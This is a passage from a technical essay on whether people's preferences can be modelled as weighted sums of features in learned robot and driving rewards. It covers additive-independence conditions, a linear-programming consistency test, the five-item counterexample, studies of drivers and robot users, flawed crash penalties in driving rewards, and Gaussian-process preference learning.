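Some preferences that look like interactions are additive. Suppose someone scores a drive by speed times smoothness, with both always positive. Each feature then matters more when the other is high. But the logarithm of the product is log(speed) + log(smoothness), and taking a logarithm never changes a ranking. Bouyssou and Pirlot make the reverse point, that the exponential of any additive value is a product that ranks every option in the same way. So a preference doesn't necessarily need an interaction term just because the most natural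 formula for it is a product.

### What gambles add

A ranking of sure outcomes doesn't determine how someone feels about risk. Suppose one coin toss gives either a fast, smooth drive or a slow, rough one, and a second gives either a fast, rough drive or a slow, smooth one. Both offer an even chance of speed and an even chance of smoothness, so any sum of a speed term and a smoothness term has the same expected value for both. But a passenger who dreads a drive that is both slow and rough will prefer the second toss.

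That passenger can still have an additive value for drives whose outcome is certain. Let V give one point for speed and one for smoothness, and suppose the passenger maximises the expected value of U = −e^(−V). U rises whenever V does, so it ranks those drives in the same order as V. The expected value of U is about −0.57 for the first toss and −0.37 for the second.

The standard treatment is Raiffa and Keeney's book, first circulated in manuscript as *Decision Analysis with Multiple Conflicting Objectives, Preferences and Value Tradeoffs* (1975). Utility is additive under risk when preferences satisfy additive independence, which means that preferences over gambles depend only on the probabilities for each feature taken separately. A person who meets this condition is indifferent between the two tosses. Utility independence is weaker, requiring only that preferences over gambles on one feature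 don't change with the fixed level of the others. If at least three features matter, suitable pairs of them are preferentially independent of the rest, and one feature is utility independent of the rest, then utility is either the additive value itself or an exponential function of it, as with U above.

Expected utility has its own continuity axiom, under which some gamble between the best and worst of any three outcomes is as good as the middle one. This axiom concerns probabilities, whereas Debreu's condition concerns small changes in features.

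Robots usually act under uncertainty, so these conditions matter for learned rewards. Abbeel and Ng's rule scores a policy by its expected feature totals, so a guaranteed ten-minute delay counts as much as a one-in-six chance of an hour's delay. If someone prefers the guaranteed delay, the rule can't represent their preferences with delay as the feature, even if a linear reward ranks all guaranteed outcomes as they would.

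### Testing a finite set of answers

Debreu's theorem applies to a person who can rank infinitely many options. A learner has only a finite list of answers, and before looking for the best weights, it can check whether any exist. As before, ψᵢ is the preferred option's features minus the rejected option's, here for answer i. Some weight vector satisfies w·ψᵢ > 0 for all m answers exactly when no multipliers λ₁ to λ_m, all non-negative and not all zero, give

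λ₁ψ₁ + λ₂ψ₂ + … + λ_mψ_m = 0.

One direction is simple. If w fits every answer, then w times the left-hand side is a sum of non-negative numbers, at least one of them positive, so it is positive. Since w times the right-hand side is zero, the two sides can't be equal.

The proof of the other direction uses the set of all weighted averages of the difference vectors, which is convex. If no combination equals zero, the origin lies outside this set, and one point of the set is nearest to it. The coordinates of that point serve as the weights w. Every difference vector ψᵢ then satisfies w·ψᵢ ≥ ‖w‖² > 0. If w·ψᵢ were smaller for some ψᵢ, moving a short way from w towards ψᵢ would reach a point of the set closer to the origin, contradicting the choice of w.

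Each difference vector can also be read as a step from a worse option to a better one. A contradiction is then a series of these steps that ends where it started. *Revealed Invariant Preference* (2024) applies this kind of test to orderings of sets. It treats the sets as points on a grid of whole numbers and uses an invariance rule to extend the ordering across the grid. Weights exist exactly when the extended ordering has no cycles.

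A linear program can carry out the check:

maximise t, subject to w·ψᵢ ≥ t for every answer and −1 ≤ w_j ≤ 1 for every weight.

If the largest possible t is positive, the weights that achieve it satisfy every strict preference, and if it is zero, no weights do. The program's dual, a companion linear program with the same optimal value, finds the weighted average of the difference vectors that is nearest to zero, measured by the sum of the absolute values of its entries. When the largest t is zero, that average is exactly zero, and combining the preferences using its multipliers gives the contradiction.

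Consider again the person whose answers about speed and smoothness gave differences of (1, −2) and (−1, 4). The program returns weights of 1 and 1/3, with t = 1/3. Now add the redundant question with difference (1, −1), and suppose the person unexpectedly takes the smoother drive, which gives a difference of (−1, 1). The program now returns t = 0, and the dual finds the multipliers 3, 1 and 2, up to scale:

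3(1, −2) + 1(−1, 4) + 2(−1, 1) = (0, 0).

With d features, if no weighted sum fits all the answers, then there is a group of at most d + 1 answers that no weighted sum fits. The program can therefore list a few conflicting answers even when the data set is large.

The person may also answer that one option is at least as good as another, which requires only w·ψᵢ ≥ 0. A combination that equals zero is then a contradiction only if it gives a positive multiplier to at least one strict preference. *Probabilistically stable revision and comparative probability* (2025) works with this mixed case for incomplete orderings, taking strict and non-strict comparisons as separate inputs.

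### Five items that no weights can fit

A finite set of preferences can pass every independence check and still not fit any weighted sum. In probability theory, Bruno de Finetti asked whether an ordering of events by how likely they seem must agree with some set of numerical probabilities if it respects independence. This is also a question about weighted sums, because an event's probability is the sum of the probabilities of its outcomes. In 1959, Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg showed that the answer is no, using an ordering of the 32 sets that five items can form.

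Let the items be five extras that a ride may include, so that each is a feature equal to 1 or 0. In one numbering of the items, the ordering contains these four preferences:

| Worse ride | Better ride | Difference for items 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| {4} | {1, 3} | (1, 0, 1, −1, 0) |
| {2, 3} | {1, 4} | (1, −1, −1, 1, 0) |
| {1, 5} | {3, 4} | (−1, 0, 1, 1, −1) |
| {1, 3, 4} | {2, 5} | (−1, 1, −1, −1, 1) |

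Items 1, 3 and 4 appear twice in each column of rides, and items 2 and 5 appear once in each, so the four differences add up to zero. Adding the four inequalities would make 2w₁ + w₂ + 2w₃ + 2w₄ + w₅ smaller than itself.

Independence holds throughout the full ordering, since adding the same extra to two rides that both lack it never changes which one ranks higher. Maclagan's *Boolean Term Orders and the Root System B_n* lists all 32 sets in order, with labels 2 and 3 swapped. Debreu's theorem doesn't apply because each feature has only two levels, with none in between to provide an exact match as the discount did in the earlier argument.

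Checking three answers at a time would not reveal the problem either. Conder and Slinko (2004), in *A Counterexample to Fishburn's Conjecture on Finite Linear Qualitative Probability*, note that independence and transitivity exclude every contradiction among two or three comparisons. If no weights fit a complete strict ordering of five items, four comparisons are always enough to show it. Six items can require five comparisons, and Conder and Slinko found orderings of seven items that require seven. *Probing the Quantitative-Qualitative Divide in Probabilistic Reasoning* (2023) describes the general conditions as an infinite list of axioms, known as finite cancellation. A learner with a particular set of answers doesn't need the list, since one linear program checks every possible combination.

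Maclagan also counted the orderings that respect independence, treating two as the same if they differ only in how the items are numbered.

| Items | Orderings that respect independence | Orderings that some weights reproduce | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 14 | 14 | 100% |
| 5 | 546 | 516 | 94.5% |
| 6 | 169,444 | 124,187 | 73.3% |
| 7 | 560,043,206 | 214,580,603 | 38.3% |

She asks whether the share tends to zero as the number of items grows. These figures don't measure how often real people have such preferences, because the count treats every ordering equally, including ones it would be strange for a person to hold. But they do mean that passing every independence check is weaker evidence for a weighted sum when there are many yes-or-no features.

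Even when no weights reproduce an ordering exactly, some may come very close. In Maclagan's example, the weights 7, 16, 10, 20 and 22 agree with the passenger on 492 of the 496 possible pairs of rides. They disagree only on the preference between {4} and {1, 3}, and on the same comparison when both rides also include item 2, item 5 or both. The contradiction test can show that no perfect fit exists, but it doesn't measure how bad the best fit is.

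A contradiction also doesn't show that the passenger is irrational. Snow (2005), in *Ordinal Subjective Foundations for Finite-domain Probability Agreement*, discusses the equivalent problem for beliefs. Someone chooses one bet from each of several pairs and expects the chosen bets to do better overall than the rejected ones, although the two collections are certain to pay the same. Snow considers this a poor way to do the task but not a violation of rational belief. Likewise, a passenger who takes the better ride in each of the four pairs gets the same total extras as one who takes the worse ride each time. This would be self-defeating if the passenger only wanted to collect extras, but it isn't a mistake if they care how the extras combine on each ride.

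### Telling mistakes from structure

Real answers contain errors, and a single error can create a contradiction. If a person answers 5 per cent of questions wrongly, a set of 100 answers is free of mistakes only 0.6 per cent of the time. Not every mistake produces a contradiction, but in a large data set some probably will. Bouyssou and Pirlot point out that this happens even when comparing the lengths of rods. If an experimenter judges slightly different rods to be equally long, a chain of such judgements can imply that two plainly different rods are equally long.

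The five-item example is particularly hard to tell from noise. The weights 3, 6, 4, 7 and 8 give equal scores to the two rides in each of the four pairs, and they don't reverse any of the passenger's other preferences. *Simplicial Complexes Obtained from Qualitative Probability Orders* (2011) notes that every ordering of five items that respects independence has weights that may tie some pairs but reverse no preferences, while some such orderings of six items do not. A person whose weights were exactly 3, 6, 4, 7 and 8 would choose at random in all four pairs, and would give the four contradictory answers one time in sixteen.

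Repeating questions can distinguish between the two explanations, and the dual program shows which ones to repeat. Under the logistic choice model, the log-odds of choosing one option over another equal w·ψ. The four differences add up to zero, so the four log-odds must too, whatever the weights. If a passenger picks the ride listed as better 80 per cent of the time in each pair, each log-odds is about 1.4 and they add up to about 5.5, which no weights can produce, however noisy the choices are.

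A looser version of this test doesn't need the logistic formula. For any weights, at least one of the four rides listed as better scores no higher than the ride it is paired with. If people choose a higher-scoring option at least half the time, and split evenly when scores are equal, the passenger should pick that ride no more than half the time. Suppose the researcher asks each question 20 times, and in all four pairs the passenger picks the ride listed as better at least 16 times. If the passenger's preferences followed a weighted sum and the answers were independent, the chance of this would be at most 0.6 per cent.

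But people remember their answers, so repeated answers may not be statistically independent. The researcher can disguise a repeated question by adding the same extra to both rides, for example by replacing {4} and {1, 3} with {2, 4} and {1, 2, 3}. The difference vector stays the same, so a weighted sum predicts the same odds. If the answers change consistently when the shared extra changes, the passenger's preferences violate independence.

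A contradiction that persists on repetition can still have more than one cause. The linear test may fail because a feature has the wrong shape, which a second linear program can check. The researcher gives every level of every feature its own weight, as Abbeel and Ng did with distances to the nearest car, and runs the test again. The new test shows whether any additive value function fits, whatever the shape of each feature's curve. *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) gives the corresponding condition. An additive value function requires that there be no contradictions when the options on the two sides are matched component by component. Ruling out contradictions only when whole options match is a weaker condition that amounts to little more than transitivity.

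The pants-and-jackets preferences fail the linear test but pass this one. The three-by-three table of speeds and smoothness fails both, so reshaping its features can't help. The five ride extras also fail both, because reshaping a feature with two levels only changes its weight. When preferences fail both tests, either they involve an interaction between features or the options differ in something the designer didn't measure.

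Passing the second test is weaker evidence than failing it. Five features with ten levels each have 50 weights instead of five, so a program can fit a short list of answers even if the person's preferences aren't additive. A researcher can guard against this by holding back some of the answers and checking whether the curved version predicts them better than the linear one.

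## How well weighted sums fit people in robotics and driving

Few people's preferences are likely to meet the conditions for an exact weighted sum. But an approximate one may be good enough for a designer if it ranks nearly all the options as the person would and its mistakes are small.

### Why the approximation can be close

The psychologist Robyn Dawes describes a striking case in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979). In an experiment by Yntema and Torgerson, people learned to estimate the worth of ellipses that varied in size, shape and greyness. The experimenters rated each ellipse on these three features and calculated its worth as

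worth = ij + jk + ik.

If the ratings run from 1 to 7, this formula violates preferential independence. When k is 1, ratings of 3 and 4 for the other two features score higher than ratings of 1 and 7, by 19 to 15. When k is 7, they score lower, by 61 to 63. No additive value function can match both rankings, even if it applies a different curve to each rating. Yet the plain sum i + j + k has a correlation of 0.97 with the true worth. If both scores followed bell curves, the sum would misorder only about 8 per cent of randomly drawn pairs at that correlation.

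The reason becomes clear when we measure each rating from the middle of its scale. With i = 4 + a, j = 4 + b and k = 4 + c,

worth = 48 + 8(a + b + c) + (ab + bc + ca).

Only the last bracket contains interactions. If every rating is within 1 of the middle, the linear part can change the worth by up to 24, and the interactions can change it by up to 3. Over the full scale, these limits rise to 72 and 27, because doubling every rating's distance from the middle doubles the linear part but quadruples the interactions.

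Near a typical point, any smooth reward function is approximately a weighted sum. The weights are the function's slopes at that point, and the error grows roughly with the square of the distance from it. A weighted sum therefore fits better when the task is narrow, because one set of weights only has to work for one kind of behaviour. For example, two sensible ways to pass the same car on the same road usually differ only slightly, so a weighted sum can rank most such pairs correctly even if the driver's full preferences are complicated. Errors are most likely on pairs that the weighted sum scores almost equally.

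Weighted sums also work better when people always prefer more of each feature, as they do with the ellipses. When one option is at least as good as another on every feature and better on some, any positive weights rank the two correctly. Katz and colleagues designed their four driving features this way and then allowed no negative weights. They could do this because the features already contained the necessary curves. For example, nobody wants ever more speed, but −(v − 1)² is highest at the preferred speed, so more of that feature is always better. When a weighted sum of such features predicts people well, it is partly because the designer built the shape of their preferences into the features.

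### How far crude weights can go

Dawes was mainly interested in weights. He called a linear model "improper" if its weights were guessed, set equal, or otherwise chosen without a best fit to data. In one of his examples, judges predicted the grades of graduate students at the University of Illinois from ten measures. Their predictions had an average correlation of 0.33 with the actual grades. Weighting the same measures equally, after rescaling them, gave 0.60. Weights fitted by regression gave 0.57 on students outside the fitting sample, and even random weights with the right signs averaged 0.51.

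These results depend on how the features are correlated. Suppose the true value of an option is 3x + y and a designer uses x + y instead, with both features on the same scale. The two scores have a correlation of 0.96 if the correlation between x and y is 0.5, 0.89 if it is 0, and only 0.42 if it is −0.9. Students who do well on one measure tend to do well on others, so the exact weights are unimportant. The weights matter more in a robot's hardest choices, where improving one feature worsens another. Once the robot has discarded every drive that is both slower and rougher than another, the faster of any two remaining drives is also the rougher one.

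Dawes also predicted results for cases as they came, whereas a robot searches for the option with the highest score, so a high correlation over ordinary cases gives little protection against a bad choice. Suppose a robot may choose any ellipse whose ratings add up to 9. The plain sum scores all of these equally, although their true worth ranges from 27 for ratings of (3, 3, 3) down to 15 for (1, 1, 7). If the weight on the last rating is 1.01 instead of 1, the robot picks (1, 1, 7), the worst of them.

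### Learning weights from taxi drivers and robot users

Ziebart and colleagues used a weighted sum to model Pittsburgh taxi drivers, and the routes it predicted shared 79 per cent of their distance with the real ones. This shows that a weighted sum can be useful outside the laboratory. Route choice suits the method because miles and turns add up along a route, and because drivers choose among existing roads, so the options are never very strange.

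But the study didn't compare a weighted sum with any other kind of reward function. The two methods the best model beat, the fastest-route model and the margin-based one, also score a route by adding up a value for each road segment. The improvement therefore came from the features and the way of learning the weights. The 21 per cent that the best model missed could be due to traffic, closed roads, passengers' requests or an interaction between features, and the overall score can't separate these.

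Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, had ten people correct a robot arm by pushing it as it carried a cup. The arm began with a wrong weight on one thing that mattered, such as keeping the cup upright, staying close to the table or avoiding a laptop. An ordinary compliant arm gives way to a push and then returns to its planned path. This one treated the push as evidence about the weights:

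new weights = old weights + α(Φ(corrected path) − Φ(planned path)),

where α sets the size of the step. If a push lowers the arm, a feature that measures closeness to the table increases, so its weight goes up and the arm plans a lower path for the rest of the movement. People spent less effort and less time correcting the learning arm than one that only gave way. In each task, though, the researchers chose the goal, and a feature already measured it. The experiment therefore shows that a robot can correct a weight quickly, and leaves open whether people's own preferences about cups and laptops add up.

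A physical correction often changes several features at once. Someone who steers away from a traffic cone also leaves the centre of the lane, and a car that learns only from the steering may infer that the driver dislikes the centre. *QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by letting people talk while they correct the machine. A language model reads a remark such as "Stay away from the cones", identifies the relevant features and proposes a change to each weight, with a level of confidence. The new weights mostly follow the words when confidence is high and the physical correction when it is low. The reward is still w·Φ, with up to six features in driving: the distances to cones, puddles and other cars, the offset from the lane centre, the risk of leaving the road, and speed.

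On a simulated road with a cone and a puddle, the average error in the weights was 0.08 with QuickLAP and 0.59 with physical corrections alone. Fifteen non-experts then used a steering wheel to teach a simulated car by three methods: corrections alone, QuickLAP, and a version that updated from language alone. QuickLAP had the lowest error, and the participants ranked it above both alternatives.

This is strong evidence that speech helps a machine find the right weights. The study couldn't have revealed a preference that no weights fit, because the simulated users had linear rewards and the human participants watched the desired behaviour before teaching it. But the participants often said things like "move to the right lane", which points to a gap in the features because it doesn't correspond directly to any of the six.

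### Weights set by hand

Many driving rewards contain no weights learned from people. In *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024) cite 13 papers that simply add up their reward terms and nine that multiply the terms by hand-tuned weights. Their objection that a plain sum gives safety the same weight as progress doesn't follow, because a designer can put the weight inside the term. One of the plain sums they list subtracts 0.1 for every tenth of a second on the road and at least 500 for a collision.

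Abouelazm and colleagues also argue that the best weights may change with the context or the manoeuvre. If drivers' preferences do change in this way, and no feature captures the context, this would count against the weighted sum itself. But they present this as a general drawback, not something they measured in drivers. Li, Jin and colleagues (2025) also describe a weighted linear combination as the typical driving reward in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving*. They report that tuning its weights often brings only limited gains because the trained car may still favour the terms with the largest numbers. Since the relative size of the terms depends on the weights, that explanation doesn't show that adding the terms is wrong.

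Driving researchers still use weighted sums of hand-designed terms. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists the terms in use, including rewards for reaching a goal, heading the right way and steering smoothly. The driving benchmark in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) has a reward with nine terms and fixed coefficients. The simple version of this reward counts only collisions, leaving the road and reaching the goal. The complex version raises the collision coefficient from 0.5 to 3 and adds smaller terms, including ones for comfort, lane position and speed.

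### Rewards that score a crash above staying parked

Knox and colleagues developed eight sanity checks for reward functions and applied them to 19 papers on autonomous driving, ten of which they studied in detail. One check compares a car that stays parked with a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Almost anyone would prefer the parked car. They could make this comparison for nine of the ten reward functions, and seven of those gave the crash the higher score.

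The reward published with CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, shows how this happens. It gives one point per metre of progress and subtracts 0.00002 for total collision damage. On a one-kilometre route, a car that crashes halfway scores 501 and a parked car scores 0. The table below gives this reward and three others that failed. The last column, calculated from Knox and colleagues' figures, is the collision penalty above which staying parked scores higher.

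| Reward and route | Parked | Crash halfway | Published collision penalty | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, 1 km in town | 0 | 501 | 0.00002 | 501 |
| Roundabout, 125 m | −50 | 601.5 | 10 | 661.5 |
| CIRL, 1 km in town | 0 | 16,900 | 100 | 17,000 |
| Highway, 1 km | 0 | about 670 | 10 | about 680 |

Raising the penalty doesn't change the score of the parked car or of a completed trip, which still scores highest. A different weight is therefore enough to correct the order in these four cases. The remaining three rewards also need changes to their features. One, for a racing game, has no collision term. The other two use a single penalty for crashes and other bad endings, so a designer would have to give crashes their own term before increasing the penalty.

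None of the seven failures is evidence against weighted sums of features. If a feature registers only crashes, a large enough weight on it will always rank the crash below the parked car. A wrong ranking would be evidence against the weighted sum only if no weights could correct it without getting another of the person's rankings wrong.

The penalties in the table depend on the length of the route. With one point per metre, a crash halfway along a ten-kilometre route would need a penalty of about 5,000 points. A designer could keep the weighted sum and either set the penalty high enough for the longest trip the car will make, or measure progress as a share of the route so that every completed trip earns the same total.

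### How much risk the weights accept

Two rewards ranked the parked car above the crash, so Knox and colleagues gave them a harder test based on gambles. Suppose a car that sets out completes its trip with probability p and otherwise crashes halfway. The indifference point is the p at which setting out scores the same as staying parked:

R(parked) = p·R(completed) + (1 − p)·R(crash).

One of the two rewards, for crossing an intersection, subtracts 0.01 for each fifth of a second and 10 for a collision, and adds 1 for getting across. Knox and colleagues estimate totals of −1 for staying parked until time runs out, 0.8 for a completed crossing and −10.1 for a crash. The equation gives p = 9.1/10.9, about 0.83, or roughly five crossings for every crash. Since each crossing covers about 20 metres, a car that crashes once every 110 metres scores as well under this reward as a car that never moves.

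The stricter reward, for driving among pedestrians, reaches the same point at one crash per 1.02 kilometres. Knox and colleagues estimate that this is still 2,000 times the crash rate of drunk American drivers aged 16 or 17. The comparison is rough, but the estimate could be far off and the gap would still be large.

This failure also concerns weights, since raising the collision penalty in the intersection reward from 10 to about 180,000 would move the indifference point to one crash per 2,000 kilometres, close to the estimate for the drunk teenager. Knox and colleagues calculated one indifference point for each reward. A single point fixes only one ratio between weights, so it can seldom contradict a weighted sum. With four features, three independent indifference points fix the direction of the weight vector, and a fourth then tests whether a weighted sum fits the person's preferences.

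### Why designers choose such weights

Designers probably set many of the low crash penalties to make training work. All eight teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues had tuned their rewards by trial and error. If the crash penalty is large at the start of training, when the car drives badly, the car learns to stay still. *DriveMind* (2025) describes an extreme case in which the reward penalizes collisions but gives nothing for progress, and trained cars settle at speeds near zero. A designer who sees this has a reason to lower the penalty, however bad they think crashes are.

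Weights chosen this way are poor evidence of what the designer wants. Knox and colleagues add that these weights may suit only the algorithm and training length the designer used while tuning. They suggest first deciding how much risk is acceptable on real roads, then starting training with a small collision penalty and raising it to the true value as the car improves.

Many designers also reward a way of driving instead of its results. Knox and colleagues are confident that 13 of the 19 papers do this, for example by penalising lane changes or any steering that isn't straight. A penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. The designers of the racing reward noticed that their cars missed the best line through the track partly because the reward kept them near the centre. The problem in these cases is the features, which measure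 something that usually accompanies good driving but that nobody wants for its own sake.

Expressing every feature in money lets a designer choose weights without observing how a car learns in training. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020, so a one-in-a-million risk of death would cost $11.60, which the designer could add to the costs of fuel and time. The reward is still a weighted sum, but its weights come from evidence about what people will pay to avoid a risk. Knox and colleagues knew of no driving reward built this way.

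Even with suitable features, people find weights hard to set. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 experienced practitioners to choose the eight weights of a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft. The practitioners tried to match the preferences of an expert who had already compared pairs of landings. Five saw only the total reward of each landing, while the other six also saw a score for how well their weights reproduced the expert's choices. Spacecraft trained on the first group's rewards landed on the pad 20 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for the second group.

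Everyone summed the same features, so the difference came from the weights. The groups were small and their results uneven. In a group of five, one complete success and four complete failures would produce an average of 20 per cent with a standard error of 20 points. Dawes's advice to use equal weights also works badly in this task unless somebody first rescales the landing features, because their scales are so different.

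In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) had a language model write rewards for a racing game as weighted sums of simpler components and set the weights. In each round, their program dropped the rewards that agreed least with earlier judgements of which car drove better and trained cars on the rest. A second model then picked the best driver. With some human feedback between rounds, this produced cars competitive with GT Sophy, a racing program that had beaten top human players. A weighted sum can therefore be enough for expert racing when its components suit the task. Because each round could change both the components and the weights, we can't tell from the result how much either contributed.

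### What a learned feature adds

Katz and colleagues come closer to testing whether drivers' preferences fit a weighted sum of particular features. Fifteen licensed drivers each answered 100 questions chosen by a program, then made the same 75 test comparisons. For each driver, the researchers fitted weights to the four hand-designed features. They then added a fifth feature, which a small neural network calculated from the car's position across the road, heading, speed and distance from the other car. They trained the network 40 times on 70 of the driver's answers, used the other 30 to select the best five versions, and averaged those five versions' accuracy on the test comparisons.

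The learned feature raised accuracy by 2 to 21 per cent for 14 of the 15 drivers. The exception was the person whose answers the original four features already predicted best. So the hand-designed sum was close to adequate for some drivers but clearly inadequate for others. Each drive in Katz and colleagues' test was the best they could find for some set of weights on the four features, so these figures apply to fairly sensible driving, not strange manoeuvres.

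They also searched 10,000 drives for the one that scored highest under each driver's reward. With only the four original features, the best drives were almost identical for everyone except one person, who had often chosen to drive backward. Sadigh and colleagues had found the same uniformity in 2017. The features nearly guarantee this result, so it is weak evidence that drivers agree. Lane keeping, speed and heading all reach their highest values when the car drives straight along a lane centre at the target speed, so only the feature for the other car can favour a different drive. Once the researchers added the learned feature, the best drives differed from person to person.

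The improvement shows that the four-feature model was flawed, but several different flaws could explain it. The network received much the same measurements as the original features, so it may mainly have learned better functions of them. For one driver, its output peaked sharply when the car pointed straight ahead and quickly fell to its minimum on either side, whereas the original heading feature, sin θ, falls by only 1.5 per cent when the car turns ten degrees from there.

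The original features also left out some information, since the one for the other car has the same value whether that car is in front or behind. When the researchers added an input based on whether the gap between the cars was growing, the network learned that this driver preferred to be ahead. The extra input didn't have this effect for everyone.

The network also processed its inputs together, so it could represent interactions, such as the value of speed depending on the distance to the other car. Some of the gain may have come from the ban on negative weights. A positive weight can't represent a driver who likes something that a feature treats as bad, but a network can learn the feature in reverse. The person who kept choosing to drive backward may be an example.

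A further experiment could separate these explanations. The researchers would first allow negative weights and see how much accuracy improved. Next, they would train a separate small network on each measurement and add the outputs, which allows a curve of any shape for each measurement but no interactions between them. If that model predicted new answers as well as the joint network did, the original features probably had the wrong shapes. If the joint network still did better for some drivers, even with more training answers, those drivers' preferences would probably involve an interaction that a sum of separate curves cannot represent.

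## Preferences for middling values and compromises

A weight on raw speed, v, can't represent a driver who likes a moderate speed. A positive weight makes the fastest drive best, a negative weight makes the slowest drive best, and a zero weight makes speed irrelevant. The feature −(v − 1)² avoids this, but only because the designer has already decided that everyone's favourite speed is 1. Linear rewards have a similar difficulty with a person who would rather have a moderate amount of two good things than a lot of one.

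### Why linear rewards favour extremes

Plot each achievable trajectory as a point, with its feature totals as coordinates. Suppose point X lies on the straight line between two others, A and B, so that X = λA + (1 − λ)B for some λ between 0 and 1. Its score is

w·X = λ(w·A) + (1 − λ)(w·B).

If X is an average of points A and B, its score under a linear reward is the same average of their scores, so at least one of them scores as high as X. The same is true if X is an average of more than two points. If the set of points is finite, or more generally closed and bounded, a linear reward therefore always has a best option among the extreme points, which are those that aren't averages of any others. Any other point can at most tie for best.

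An option that scores below such an average does even worse. Suppose three drives score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4) for speed and smoothness. With non-negative weights w₁ and w₂, the first two drives score w₁ and w₂, and the moderate drive scores 0.4(w₁ + w₂). The larger weight is at least 0.5(w₁ + w₂), so the moderate drive never scores best, except when both weights are zero and all three drives tie. Yet a passenger may well choose it, because each of the other two is as bad as possible in one respect.

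Negative weights can fit that choice. The passenger's preferences give differences of (−0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, −0.6), and weights of −1 and −1 satisfy both. A program that allows negative weights would therefore wrongly model the passenger as disliking both speed and smoothness. The error shows up if the passenger is also asked to compare (0.5, 0.5) with (0.4, 0.4) and prefers the first. The new difference is (0.1, 0.1), and twice this plus the other two differences equals zero, so no weights fit all three answers.

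A different rule does select the moderate drive. Take (1, 1) as the ideal and choose the drive that minimises the largest weighted shortfall from it:

max(w₁(1 − φ₁), w₂(1 − φ₂)).

When both weights are 1, the moderate drive's largest shortfall is 0.6, compared with 1 for each of the others. The moderate drive stays best until one weight is more than about 1.67 times the other.

A weighted sum can also fit the passenger's choice if the features are first reshaped. Taking their square roots is enough, as it was for the pants and jackets. With equal weights, the moderate drive then scores 1.26 and the others score 1.

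### Teaching a robot to play mini-golf

Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020), in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, tested people's preferences in a task where the best option is often in the middle. A robot arm hit a golf ball towards eight targets. The researchers fixed some of its joints so that only the shot's speed and angle, the two features, could vary. Each of ten people gave the targets different scores from 2 to 9. The robot knew neither the scores nor where the targets were, and had to learn by asking which of two shots the person preferred.

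A linear reward over these features can favour hard or soft shots, and left or right ones. The shot it rewards most always lands near a corner of the area the ball can reach, so it can't represent a preference for a target near the middle. The alternative was a Gaussian process, a flexible model that can put the highest reward anywhere.

Each person answered 50 questions in shuffled order. The linear program and the Gaussian-process program each chose 15 by information gain, and a second Gaussian process learned from 15 random questions. The remaining five were a random test set. Each person then watched the best shot according to each learned reward and rated it from 1 to 9.

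| Reward | Questions | Test answers predicted | Rating of best shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Chosen | 62% | 3.4 |
| Gaussian process | Random | 62% | 5.1 |
| Gaussian process | Chosen | 74% | 6.9 |

Each person answered only five test questions, so 74 per cent means 37 correct predictions out of 50 and 62 per cent means 31. The difference in accuracy is statistically significant but amounts to six answers. The ratings give a clearer result, and they measure whether the robot ends up doing something good, which matters more to a user. The linear reward occasionally received a high rating when the person's favourite target was near the edge.

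Part of the gap may come from the choice of questions. The linear program mostly asked about shots near the boundary, where its best options lie, so it collected little information about the middle. Fitting both kinds of reward to the same answers would separate the effect of the questions from the effect of the reward's form. The researchers designed the task so that a linear reward over speed and angle would struggle, so the study shows how badly such a reward can fail, but not how often this happens in ordinary tasks.

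### How a Gaussian process learns from comparisons

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. It has no fixed formula for the reward and assumes only that similar trajectories probably have similar rewards. For any finite list of trajectories, their rewards follow a joint normal distribution. A formula called a kernel gives the covariance between the rewards of any two, for example

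k(x, x′) = e^(−θ‖x − x′‖²),

where x and x′ are the trajectories' feature lists and θ controls how quickly the similarity fades with distance. If θ is 4, the rewards of two trajectories 0.25 apart have a correlation of 0.78, and at a distance of 1 it is only 0.02.

Bıyık, Huynh and their co-workers model a person's answers with a curve much like the logistic one:

P(A preferred to B) = F((f(A) − f(B)) / (√2σ)).

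Here f is the unknown reward, F is the cumulative normal distribution and σ measures the noise in the person's answers. The program collects the rewards of all the trajectories in the questions into one list, **f**, and finds the values that maximise

log P(answers | **f**) − ½ **f**ᵀK⁻¹**f**,

where K is the table of covariances. The first term is larger when the rewards fit the answers. The second penalises large rewards and large differences between similar trajectories. The program then uses the curvature around the maximum to estimate how uncertain the rewards are, which it needs for choosing the next question. To predict the reward of a new trajectory, it combines the fitted values using the new trajectory's covariance with each of the old ones.

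For example, suppose speed runs from 0 to 1 and somebody prefers 0.5 both to 0 and to 1. A linear reward would need a positive weight for the first answer and a negative weight for the second. With θ = 4 and √2σ = 1, the Gaussian process gives a reward of 0.54 to the middle speed and −0.12 to each end. It also predicts 0.29 at a speed of 0.25, which the person has never seen. Two answers are enough to produce a hump. (The example leaves out one step. Comparisons reveal only differences in reward, so Bıyık and colleagues adjust the kernel to fix the reward at zero for one arbitrary trajectory.)

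This search still has a single peak, as with a linear reward, because each answer depends on the difference between two unknown values. But every question can add two more unknowns, and a designer has no weights to read. The method also suits only short feature lists. Bıyık (2022), in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, explains that Gaussian processes are hard to fit to large data sets and need more data as the number of features grows.

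Bıyık and colleagues compared a linear model with a more flexible Gaussian process in simulated driving and tossing tasks. They generated answers from random linear and random quadratic rewards, with five runs for each kind of reward and up to 200 questions per run. When the true reward was linear, the linear model learned faster, although the Gaussian process eventually matched it. When the true reward was quadratic, the Gaussian process did better, and the linear model's accuracy varied widely depending on how well a linear function approximated the quadratic reward. The researchers suggest that a program could keep both models and use the answers to determine which fits.

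### Adding the square of a feature

A cheaper repair is to keep the linear model and add the square of a feature to its list. If someone's favourite speed is c, their reward might be

−(v − c)² = 2cv − v² − c².

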